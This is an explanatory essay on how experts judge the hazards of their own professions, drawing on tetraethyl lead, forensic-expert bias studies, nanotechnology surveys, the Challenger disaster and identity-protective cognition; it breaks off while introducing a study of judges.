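# How technical experts judge the hazards their own profession creates

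## What does it mean to judge a hazard of one's own making?

Chemists, nuclear engineers, physicians, programmers and AI researchers all make or use things that can hurt people, and they are usually the first people asked how dangerous those things are. For about half a century, psychologists, sociologists and historians have studied their answers to learn whether specialists see such dangers differently from everyone else, what explains any difference, and why some professions have become more careful than others. The evidence is hard to interpret because the people who know most about a process often gain most from it.

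On 8 May 1925 a reporter asked Thomas Midgley whether it was dangerous to get tetraethyl lead on one's hands. Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, knew the compound as well as almost anyone. In December 1921 his laboratory had found that a few grams of it in a gallon of gasoline stopped engines from knocking, and the mixture had been on sale since 1923. By the spring of 1925 at least fifteen workers had died making the concentrate, according to the historian Bill Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994). "No; let me show you," Midgley said. He sent for some of the pure compound, washed his hands in it and dried them on a handkerchief. According to The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925), he said that he would be taking no chance if he did that every day. He also said that exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public,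 and that the company had not tested what the fumes did in the streets.

### Hazard, risk, risk perception, risk norm

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. This definition is close to the glossary entry in a National Academies Press volume on understanding risk, which gives examples ranging from viruses and radioactivity to toys and drunk driving. A risk combines the chance of a harm with how bad the harm would be. Tetraethyl lead was the same hazard in a sealed pipe as on an open factory floor, but the risk to a worker beside it was much greater on the open floor.

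OPSS, the British regulator of product safety, defines risk in nearly the same way, but there is less agreement on the word than this suggests. Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". The committee worked for four years, gave up, and proposed that each author choose a definition and explain it. Stan Kaplan, a risk researcher, told the story to the society in 1996, and O'Reilly's *The Words of Risk Analysis* quotes it. People who rate "the risk" of something on a questionnaire may therefore each be answering a slightly different question.

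Risk perception is a person's judgment of how large a risk is, as measured by ratings, rankings or probabilities. Some writers also use the phrase for fear or for general attitudes to a technology. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Perception* covers these uses too, and notes that a researcher can check an estimate of deaths against mortality records, where they exist, but cannot check a feeling of dread that way.

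A risk norm is what members of a profession expect of one another in handling a hazard. Norms differ between workplaces that handle the same substance. Engineers at du Pont, which made most of the tetraethyl lead, came to expect a closed system that kept the reaction away from the workers. Charles Kettering recalled a different and lethal norm on the small packing line in Dayton, Ohio, where he said the men threw the pure compound at one another and talked about "sissies". Kettering was Midgley's superior and had a reason to blame the dead men, so one should take his account with some care.

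### What experts believe, say and do

Studies of experts often don't distinguish between what experts believe, what they say in public, and what they do. An anonymous survey answer may be close to what an expert believes, while a newspaper interview is what the expert says in public, and a decision about whether to buy ventilation equipment is something the expert does.

Midgley's case is unusual because his private letters survive. The General Motors Institute, now Kettering University, released them in 1991, and Kovarik quotes them at length. Midgley's private and public statements about exhaust fumes agree. Early in 1923, he wrote to an oil-industry engineer that exhaust did not hold "enough lead to worry about". This suggests he believed it, although he may also have wanted to reassure the engineer. His statements about skin contact agree less well. In December 1922, he warned a Cornell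 scientist that the compound irritated the skin and that nobody should breathe it. In the same letter, he mentioned that "several of our boys" had painter's colic, a form of lead poisoning, and said this was nothing to worry about. A month later, he was turning down speaking invitations because the work had affected his lungs.

A company's conduct is a third record of how its experts judge a hazard. In the interview where he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead, Midgley also told The World that any worker who spilled the compound on himself lost his job. It is hard to see why a firm would dismiss a man for an exposure that its leading expert thought harmless even if repeated daily.

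The distinction matters because better information might correct a mistaken belief, but it does nothing about a person who already knows the truth and says otherwise. Outsiders often cannot tell whether someone is mistaken or misrepresenting what they know. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), part of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights. Managers put it near 1 in 100,000, which would allow a launch every day for 300 years with one expected loss. The managers may not have believed their own figure, but Feynman also allowed that they may have "sincerely believed it to be true", in which case the engineers' knowledge had never reached them.

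### Four explanations for an expert's estimate

Better knowledge, material interest, professional identity and selection into the field could each lead a specialist to rate a risk far lower than other people do. Each can also push an estimate up, and they leave different patterns in the data.

If experts judge a hazard differently because they know more, their estimates should match what happened more closely than other people's do. Their advantage should be largest in fields where they quickly find out about their mistakes. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, call this property of a field its "learnability", and conclude that experts' probabilities are often wrong where background data or feedback on outcomes is missing.

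*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared how 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots and 28 trainees from the same academy judged risk. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The pilots gave significantly lower ratings to five of them, and this was mostly justified, since four of the five were among the rarest in the accident record. Across all 13, the pilots' ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents occurred (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), against -0.04 for the trainees. In five imagined emergencies, though, people with more flight hours chose the riskier option more often, and Thomson and colleagues suspect overconfidence. Age could explain some of that, since the pilots were about a decade older than the trainees.

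Experts have a smaller advantage in other comparisons. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, asked insurance underwriters and university students how likely people were to die of various causes. The underwriters did only slightly better, and both groups overestimated the chances of dying.

If material interest shapes an expert's estimate of a hazard, the estimate should move when the stake changes and the facts do not. It should be lowest for the expert's own product and should drift back after a change of employer. Midgley certainly had a stake in mind when he wrote to Kettering in March 1923, reckoning on a fifth of all the gasoline sold in the country, at three cents gross a gallon. An expert with a stake need not be lying. People can be completely sincere while engaging in motivated reasoning, which means weighing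 evidence so as to reach a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. Interest can also favour high estimates, as it does for a consultant who sells safety equipment or a scientist whose grants depend on a danger.

Professional identity is the part of a person's standing and self-respect that comes from belonging to a profession. A chemist who earned nothing from leaded gasoline could still take an attack on it as an attack on chemistry. *Ethyl* (Kovarik 2005) recounts that in November 1924 the New York Times contrasted the chemists' "scientific view" of the additive with "the sentimental" one. On those terms, a worried chemist could lose professional standing as well as money. Psychologists use the term identity-protective cognition for motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group. If it affects how experts judge hazards, low estimates should appear even among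 members of the profession with no financial stake, such as students and retirees. Members should also give low estimates for products that the profession makes but they do not sell, and hold to them more firmly when critics attack the profession itself. Public-health physicians have a professional identity too, which might lead them to higher estimates.

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins them or who answers a survey, rather than from what membership does to people. If selection explains the gap, it should exist by the first day of training. Following the same people over time would reveal the effect, because their views would stay the same while the group's average shifted as the worried ones left.

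Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, looked for this among 206 American forensic psychologists, who assess defendants for courts. Neal measured their support for the death penalty on a nine-point scale and asked whose death-penalty cases they would take. The 140 who would work for any side averaged 3.33. The 18 who would work for the defence but refuse the prosecution averaged 2.04. Nobody would work for the prosecution and refuse the defence, so the sorting ran in one direction only. Someone who later compared the two sides' reports would find the defence experts more favourable to defendants, and could easily blame the fee. (Neal had mailed 962 questionnaires and received 351 completed ones, so the study has a selection question of its own.)

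The same sorting of scientists happened with leaded gasoline. General Motors offered the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson a study of the additive, tetraethyl lead. He refused because the terms left too little freedom of investigation, and in October 1924 he called the additive "one of the most dangerous things in the country today". Any scientist who accepted General Motors' terms therefore differed from Henderson before the work began, at least in being willing to accept limits that he would not.

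### The benchmark problem

A survey may find that the public thinks a technology dangerous while its engineers think it safe. That disagreement does not show who is wrong, so it is not evidence that the engineers are complacent or the public ignorant. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine comparisons of experts with the public and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. Most such studies had not checked anyone's accuracy.

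Two groups can differ when neither has made a mistake. Suppose a town has two factories. The old one kills two workers every year, in accidents that never kill more than five people at once. The new one kills nobody in an ordinary year, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 5,000. Two groups of engineers could read the same file, believe every figure in it, and still disagree about which factory is more dangerous.

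- One group counts expected deaths per year. For the new factory that is 5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5, against 2 for the old one, so the old factory is four times as dangerous.
- The other group looks at the worst case. That is 5,000 deaths against 5, so the new factory is a thousand times as dangerous.

More facts would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what to count. Motive can still influence the choice of measure. If everyone who counts deaths per year turns out to work at the new factory, it would help to know how they counted before they took the job. Real experts mix the two measures. Among equally common incidents, the helicopter pilots gave higher risk ratings to the ones they thought more likely to injure or kill. This partly explains why their ratings followed frequency so loosely.

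A charge of bias needs better support than a difference between two averages. That support can come from a record of outcomes, an experiment that changes only the motive, or a comparison between experts who have the same information.

Outcome records are the most direct test of a risk estimate. The shuttle fleet lost two vehicles in 135 flights, which supports the engineers' estimate and puts the managers' off by a factor of more than a thousand. But records of rare events accumulate slowly. If the new factory's chance of exploding is 1 in 10,000 a year, it has a 99.6 percent chance of getting through forty years without an explosion. If the risk is ten times higher, it still has a 96 percent chance, so forty years without an explosion would be little help in deciding which figure is right.

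Slow harms are similarly hard to judge from outcomes. In 1925 Midgley told the reporter that two years of sales, perhaps 300 million gallons, had not affected a single garage man, and he called this better than any laboratory test. It was a fair test for sudden poisoning but almost no test of what small doses do over decades. The systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* has since attributed a worldwide pandemic of lead poisoning and millions of premature deaths to the additive. But a terrible outcome does not by itself prove that the estimate was biased, because honest people with poor data also get things wrong. The better evidence against Midgley predates the outcome. Four leading experts warned him during 1922, and at the end of that year he admitted to the Surgeon General that he had no experimental data.

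Experiments can isolate the motive before anyone is harmed. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard scales of dangerousness. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, the average prosecution expert scores an offender above roughly four in five of the defence experts. Two different averages for the same offender cannot both be right, so the hiring party shifted the judgement of at least one group, though the experiment does not show which.

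Evidence that an expert's judgment shifted also leaves open which motive shifted it. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) lists a sense of being on a team, tunnel vision and financial dependence as separate ways in which a hired expert can lose impartiality. Only the last is plainly a material interest. In the paper's experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students were randomly assigned to one side or to the court and then judged a witness's credibility. Their final ratings did not differ by side, so a study that recorded only those ratings would have found no bias. But they weighed the evidence differently, and those working for the defence gave more emphasis to whatever undermined the witness.

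That leaves comparisons between equally informed experts, which are appealing in principle but hard to find. One example is from September 1924, when a group of du Pont chemists visited Standard Oil's new tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey. They saw workers unbolt the reaction vessels on an open floor and scrape out the steaming lead residue with shovels. Both companies knew the chemistry and stood to profit from the additive, yet the visitors were "greatly shocked". Standard dismissed their warnings, and five men at Bayway died within weeks.

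This suggests that a stake in the product does not by itself determine an expert's estimate of its hazard, though the two groups were not in quite the same position. Du Pont had been making the compound for a year and had already lost workers to it. The description of the visit also comes from du Pont's internal history, and du Pont had wanted to keep the manufacturing for itself. Its engineers then built a closed version of the same process, far safer in design, which started up in January 1925, but four workers died in that unit the same winter.

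## Do people who make a technology see less risk in it?

In the best-known comparison of expert and public views of danger, *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked 15 experts and three groups of lay people to rate 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The lay groups came from the League of Women Voters, a college, and the Active Club, a service club for business and professional people. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky.

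The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power first, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts ranked it twentieth, just below railroads, in the table that Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, reprints. But the experts thought surgery, X-rays, swimming and non-nuclear electric power were riskier than the lay groups did.

People usually take the study to mean that experts judge risk by deaths, while everyone else also responds to other things. The psychologists obtained technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' average scores followed those estimates so closely that they seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual deaths, while the lay scores followed them only moderately.

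Two lay groups guessed that nuclear power kills 20 and 27 people in an ordinary year, according to a table in *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching notes. Technical estimates ranged from 16 to 600, with a middle value of about 100. But almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the main technical assessment of the time, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year with 100 reactors running. The lay groups, League members and students, were worried about the worst case, much as an engineer who focuses on worst cases would be when judging the factory that might explode.

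The close match between the experts' judgments and the death figures is less impressive for nuclear power than for handguns. Officials count gunshot deaths, but nobody had counted the victims of a major reactor accident, so the "technical estimate" was an inference about processes that nobody fully understood. Experts and lay people disagreed most about nuclear power, and there the experts' judgments matched an estimate made by other experts.

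### Which experts, and compared with whom?

Fifteen people is a small sample from which to generalize about experts, and no single person is an expert on mountain climbing, contraceptives and reactors. In 2002 the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg called the picture of expert judgment drawn from this study an "urban legend", partly because the sample was so small. Before running their own test on underwriters, Wright and colleagues pointed out that for years this had been the only study to check whether experts or lay people estimated death rates more accurately.

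Later comparisons had a different weakness. Rowe and Wright noticed that the groups being compared differed in much more than expertise. Age, sex and education are all associated with how risky people think things are, and none of the studies they reviewed had matched its groups on them. Thomson and colleagues give an example from a survey about the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000. Of the computer experts, 93 percent were men and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 63 and 41 percent of the lay people, and the experts were ten years younger on average. If the experts worried less, the reason could be their knowledge, their sex or their education.

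Matching experts to laypeople by age, sex and education can make the expert sample unrepresentative. Most computer experts are young, educated men, so a sample of older women with little schooling would represent the profession badly. Thomson and colleagues avoided this problem because their Turkish pilots and trainees were all men from the same academy. Differences in sex or schooling therefore don't explain the pilots' lower ratings for some incidents, though age might.

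Sjöberg also argued, in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), that experts perceive about as much risk as the public does, except when they judge hazards they are themselves responsible for managing, which they rate as drastically smaller. On this view, being responsible for a hazard affects how much risk someone sees in it far more than being an expert does.

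CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg. Specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but rated radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, as high as the public did. They understood radiation equally well in both cases, but their industry created only the nuclear hazards, so responsibility might explain the difference. However, radon does cause a good deal of lung cancer, so the specialists may have been right about both. Separating the effect of responsibility from that of knowledge requires comparing specialists who know the same technology but have different jobs in it.

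### Nanomaterials: makers, testers and regulators

Researchers can use nanotechnology to compare how people who make a technology and people who don't judge its risks. Engineers in this field build or alter materials at the scale of single atoms and molecules. At that scale, a familiar substance can become more reactive, and its particles can be small enough to pass through cell walls. In the 2000s, products containing such materials were already on sale while scientists knew little about their effects on health, so nobody could look up how risky they were.

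Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed 20 scientists at an American research university for a 2007 paper. Some were upstream scientists, who develop a technology, and these were mostly physicists, chemists and engineers. Others were downstream scientists, such as toxicologists and epidemiologists, who study its effects. Most of the upstream scientists saw no new or substantial risk, while most of the downstream scientists worried about unforeseen and possibly serious ones.

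The upstream scientists were confident despite knowing little about toxicity. The historian Cyrus Mody reports in *The larger world of nano* (2008) that nearly all the nanoscientists Powell interviewed got their information on toxicity from outlets such as the New York Times and CNN. Only one had read any peer-reviewed article about it. Yet they felt sure that the public, which relied on the same news, was being irrational.

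Powell had spoken to a handful of people on one campus. For *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014), Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues put similar questions to 404 specialists in the United States and Canada in 2010. The specialists were people who make nanomaterials, people who study their effects on health and the environment, and scientists and officials in government agencies. Respondents rated 14 situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics or in a workplace, from "almost no risk" to "high risk". The researchers combined the ratings into an index with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

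| | Makers | Effects researchers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 180 | 121 | 103 |
| Response rate | 16% | 33% | 32% |
| Average score on the risk index | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Said benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Answered "don't know" to that question | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Men | 89% | 60% | 65% |
| Trained only in physical sciences | 85% | 14% | 6% |

Makers gave the lowest risk ratings and regulators the highest, although the gap between them was under half a standard deviation. All three groups ranked the 14 situations in much the same order, with computer chips as the least risky. They disagreed most about workplaces, where the people exposed would include the makers.

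The same people also rated ten other technologies, including nuclear power plants, pesticides and vaccines, and the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Makers of nanomaterials saw less risk than regulators did in their own technology but not in technology in general, which is the pattern Sjöberg described.

Makers also agreed more strongly that nanomaterials offer benefits the ordinary forms of the same substances do not (an average of 3.50 on a four-point scale) than that they pose risks the ordinary forms do not (2.89). Effects researchers averaged 3.30 and 3.16. It is hard to see why a new property should be much more likely to bring new benefits than new harms, and wishful thinking is one explanation for the makers' answers. A more mundane one is that physicists see the benefits every day in their work and hardly ever see the harms.

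Beaudrie and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the job itself did not explain the gap. Group membership accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. Women gave higher ratings than men, and after allowing for sex and year of graduation, the difference between makers and effects researchers was no longer significant. Allowing for discipline and employer also removed the difference between makers and regulators. People's views on other technologies, on precaution and on how new the risks were predicted their ratings much better than group membership did.

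This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Because 97 percent of the regulators worked for a government, controlling for government employment leaves little variation with which to detect an effect of being a regulator. Controlling for attitudes could also hide part of the job's effect, because the job may shape those attitudes. For example, someone who spends ten years trying to test nanoparticles with unsuitable methods may come to see the risks as new and uncertain. A survey taken at a single time can't show whether people brought their attitudes to the work or developed them there.

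Bertoldo, Mays and colleagues (2016), in *Great deeds or great risks?*, asked specialists to describe their scientific background and their role in nanotechnology. Their views differed by background but not by role. Physicists and chemists mostly saw opportunity, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists saw both opportunity and risk, and environmental scientists split between the two views. This favours training, or whatever leads a student to choose physics over biology, as the explanation, and counts against the idea that specialists are simply protecting their own products. But specialists described their own roles, and because few physicists take jobs testing toxicity, the sample may have included too few unusual combinations of background and role to separate their effects.

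*Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) describes two years that Johansson spent among nanoscientists and toxicologists in Sweden and California. The nanoscientists played down the dangers of their materials and talked about them with affection, while the toxicologists emphasized how unpredictable the materials were. Despite this difference, both groups followed the same norms of laboratory safety, so seeing less risk did not by itself make the nanoscientists careless.

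Beliefs about risk may matter more for precautions that take extra effort to add. Mody describes a survey of 82 laboratories and manufacturers, 35 of which said their nanomaterials posed no special risks. Those that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor the workplace and to handle nanomaterial waste separately. The belief may have led to the precautions, but a firm that already monitors its air is also more likely to find something to worry about.

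One survey from the same period seems to contradict this. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele, Elizabeth Corley and colleagues compared 363 leading American nanoscientists with a national sample of 1,015 adults. More than 30 percent of the scientists were concerned about risks to human health, compared with 20 percent of the public, and 20 percent were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15 percent of the public. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, Scheufele attributed the difference to the scientists' knowing that the research had not been done. Most of the public had barely heard of nanotechnology.

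The findings mostly don't contradict each other, because the studies compared makers with different groups. Powell and Beaudrie's team compared them with other specialists, while Scheufele's team compared nanoscientists with the public. Makers can worry more than people who have never thought about the subject and less than people who study its dangers. The order of the groups also depended on the harm. The public worried more than the scientists about lost privacy (44 against 30 percent), a nanotechnology arms race (33 against 15) and lost American jobs (38 against 6). The scientists may have worried less about jobs because few of them stood to lose a factory job, whereas toxicity is a scientific question that they had begun to hear a good deal about by 2007.

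### The certainty trough

Makers in the 2010 survey were also the most certain of the three groups. Only 11 percent of them answered "don't know" when asked to weigh risks against benefits, compared with 23 percent of regulators. This is the opposite of what a well-known idea in the sociology of science would suggest.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed this idea in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers, officers and politicians came to believe particular figures for the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In peacetime nobody could fire an intercontinental missile along the route it would take in a war, so the figures came from tests on other routes and from calculations, each of which included assumptions that somebody had chosen.

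MacKenzie found that uncertainty about the figures first fell and then rose with distance from the work that produced them. It was fairly high among the people who did the tests and calculations, who knew where the weak points were. It was lowest, at the trough of the curve, among people who were committed to the missile programme and used its figures without having produced them. It was highest among people who stood outside the programme or backed a rival. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, was in this last group. He favoured bombers, had doubted missiles for years, and made their accuracy an issue in the campaign.

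MacKenzie (1998) himself says in *The Certainty Trough* that the curve is schematic. It summarizes several pieces of research and does not plot measurements. It also describes how sure people are rather than how much risk they see, and a person can be quite unsure about a technology and still think it fairly safe. The horizontal axis mixes distance with loyalty. Goldwater's place on it came from his support for bombers at least as much as from any lack of information.

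Whether the nanotechnology results fit the curve depends on what the makers count as producing. If making the materials puts them at the near end of the curve, they are much more certain than it predicts. But their certainty is about safety, and toxicologists produce the knowledge about that. The makers use this knowledge, mostly second-hand from newspapers, which would put them in the trough, where the curve predicts certainty. The second reading seems right, but anyone who can decide after seeing the results who counts as a producer can make the curve fit any result.

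Other writers have applied the trough to fields as different as climate science and AI. MacKenzie had supposed that producers know a technology's limits best, but Myanna Lahsen raised a serious objection in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), which drew on interviews and time spent among people who build computer models of the global climate. Modelers were sometimes worse at spotting their models' shortcomings than certain users, such as atmospheric scientists who worked with observations. It was also often unclear who was a producer and who was a user, because many groups contribute to a single model.

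### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The accident left unusually good evidence of how people's confidence in the shuttle's safety varied with their place in the organization.

The gap between the working engineers' estimate for the whole shuttle and the managers', a thousand times lower, looks like the near end and the trough of MacKenzie's curve. Feynman also collected four separate estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail, and these fit less well:

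- An independent engineer who consulted for NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100.
- Engineers at NASA's Marshall center, which oversaw the engines, put it at 1 in 300.
- Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, put it at 1 in 10,000.
- NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000.

The managers were the most confident, as MacKenzie would expect. But the builders came next, and their estimate of the risk was over 30 times lower than that of the engineers who checked their work from outside the company. Feynman based his own estimate on the test record. The engines had suffered about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At 500 seconds a mission, this comes to 1 in 500 for each engine on each flight, before counting the problems that the engineers knew about and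 had not solved. The builders' figure was 20 times lower. Feynman spoke to the Rocketdyne engineers informally, so it is unclear how many people shared the estimate or how they reached it. Their estimate fits Sjöberg's claim about responsibility better than it fits MacKenzie's trough.

The most pessimistic estimate for the booster rockets came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had to plan for rocket failures. Ullian counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might reduce it to 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

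None of this explains how people who inspected the O-rings came to accept damage to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's answer, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), was normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a known warning sign as acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. Vaughan traced the same sequence again and again in NASA's records:

1. A test or flight produced a sign of danger, such as a burnt O-ring.
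2. Engineers and managers formally acknowledged it as a possible threat.
3. They reviewed the evidence and looked for a cause and a fix.
4. They formally accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

Each round of review looked like careful engineering, but it changed what the next round would treat as normal. When new damage appeared, the reviewers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed no erosion of the rings.

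Feynman gives an example of the reasoning. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it through the full radius, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. An engineer would say the bridge had failed, because beams aren't designed to crack.

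The warnings were also hard to interpret as they came in. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three reasons they seemed less serious. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. Some were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine, so engineers took regular damage as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

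Each safe return then counted as evidence of low risk, but the evidence was weak. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. Engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79 percent (0.99²⁴) at the engineers' figure and over 99.9 percent at the managers'. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right, which was little reason to prefer their figure.

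Vaughan's account complicates the simple contrast between doubting engineers and confident managers. According to a passage from Vaughan's book quoted in Times Higher Education, the belief that the joints were an acceptable risk developed among the managers and engineers who worked most closely on them. Senior officials and safety staff knew about the damage to the joints, but they depended on that group for tests and analysis, so each review approved the group's judgment and passed it up the hierarchy. Vaughan also writes that the schedule allowed time to stop flights for a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of an ambiguous one.

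The night before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Because the engineers had accepted the joints on flight after flight, they had to prove that this flight was different.

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and engineers had come to accept that too. Days after the accident the program's manager still doubted that foam was the cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigation found nearly the same organizational causes as in 1986. Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff, so it wasn't an independent test of the theory, but the long record of accepted foam damage doesn't depend on her interpretation.

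### When nearness raises doubt

People grow more doubtful about a technology when their work keeps showing them its failures. Ullian's job was to plan for failed rockets, and toxicologists look for damaged cells. The du Pont chemists who were shocked by Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in 1924 had already lost workers to the compound. Working closely with a technology lowers doubt when the work mostly produces successes and someone else studies the harm, as with the nanoscientists who made materials and read about toxicity in the newspaper. Sjöberg's surveys and the case of the Rocketdyne engineers suggest that responsibility for a technology also lowers doubt, though in both cases its effect is hard to separate from those of loyalty and knowledge.

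Experts who have fewer doubts are sometimes right. The Turkish pilots received a detailed report after every accident, and their lower ratings were mostly justified. They worried less because they had learned how often things go wrong. The O-ring engineers had no good way to learn that from two dozen flights.

Seeing failures did not keep the engineers who worked on the space shuttle's O-rings doubtful. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each launch, and engineers took the joints apart and could measure how far the gas had burned into the rings. They had about as close a view of the hazard as anyone could have, but for years it reassured them because they compared each ring with the last one that had held.

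## Does professional identity distort how evidence of harm is read?

The engineers who inspected the shuttle's O-rings misjudged what they saw, but their mistake can be explained without assuming they wanted to make it. Identity-protective cognition would be a different kind of error, because the person who makes it has something to gain from reading the evidence a particular way.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, used the idea to explain why Americans with different politics disagree about facts, such as whether humans are warming the climate. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes a mechanism that runs roughly like this:

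1. An opinion about a fact becomes a badge of membership, so that holding the other opinion looks disloyal.
2. Evidence appears that contradicts the group's opinion and would lower the group's standing if people believed it.
3. A member has little to gain from being right alone, because one citizen's opinion has almost no effect on the hazard. Disagreeing with friends and colleagues can cost a lot.
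4. Without noticing it, the member looks harder for flaws in the unwelcome evidence than in evidence that suits the group.

Kahan told InformalScience that people who reason this way are "too rational" because they handle the information in the way that matters most to their own lives.

Suppose the results of a new study are three times as likely if a solvent causes cancer as if it doesn't. A reader should then triple the odds that the solvent causes cancer, whatever those odds were before. A chemist who is protecting a professional identity might treat the study as worthless and leave the odds unchanged, even though the same chemist would have tripled them if the study had been about another industry's product.

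The third step fits professionals less well than it fits voters. A chemist who is wrong about a solvent may breathe it, so they have a lot to gain from being right. But on a question such as whether leaded gasoline harmed city children, one chemist in 1925 was nearly as powerless as one voter, and needed colleagues' good opinion to get hired and published. The theory therefore seems to predict the most distortion when the harm falls on people outside the profession. The 2010 survey of nanomaterial specialists doesn't fit that prediction well, since makers and regulators disagreed most about workplaces.

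### The white-male effect

In American surveys, white men tend to rate many kinds of risk lower than women and minorities do. The gap remains after researchers control for education, and women give higher ratings than men even among scientists who specialize in risk assessment. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that white men gave lower ratings because they were defending an identity, and tested this on 1,800 people.

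Kahan and his colleagues measured each person's outlook on two scales. One ran from hierarchical (authority should follow settled social roles) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves without interference) to communitarian. Race and sex alone did not predict how much risk people saw. On environmental risks, the gap between white men and everyone else came from white men who were both hierarchical and individualist. They make up less than a sixth of the population, according to a summary by Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, and were so sceptical of these risks that they lowered the average level of concern for all white men.

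Kahan's explanation is that these men gain status from authority in commerce and industry, and some of them from owning guns. Calling industry or guns dangerous implies that someone should restrict the source of that status. If he is right, these men should worry more than other people about activities that threaten their position. Kahan reports that later survey data showed this.

The study is good evidence that people's fears follow their values, but weaker evidence about how they interpret findings, because it didn't measure how anyone responded to new evidence. A man who dislikes regulation probably has friends who share his view and reads newspapers critical of regulation, so he may have heard different facts. The result also suggests a selection effect, since some professions may recruit many men with this outlook.

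### The same case with different defendants

An experiment can test more directly how people read evidence by changing only who benefits from it. The Cultural Cognition Project describes an earlier study in which Kahan's team showed 200 members of the public the same film of a protest. Half believed the protesters opposed abortion, and half believed they opposed the American military's ban on openly gay members. People with opposite outlooks disagreed about whether they had seen the protesters block and threaten passers-by.

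Those people were playing jurors. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, tested whether judges would respond the same way. They recruited 253 American state judges, mostly at judicial conferences, along with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. All of them imagined being a judge and decided two cases, each involving an ambiguously worded law.

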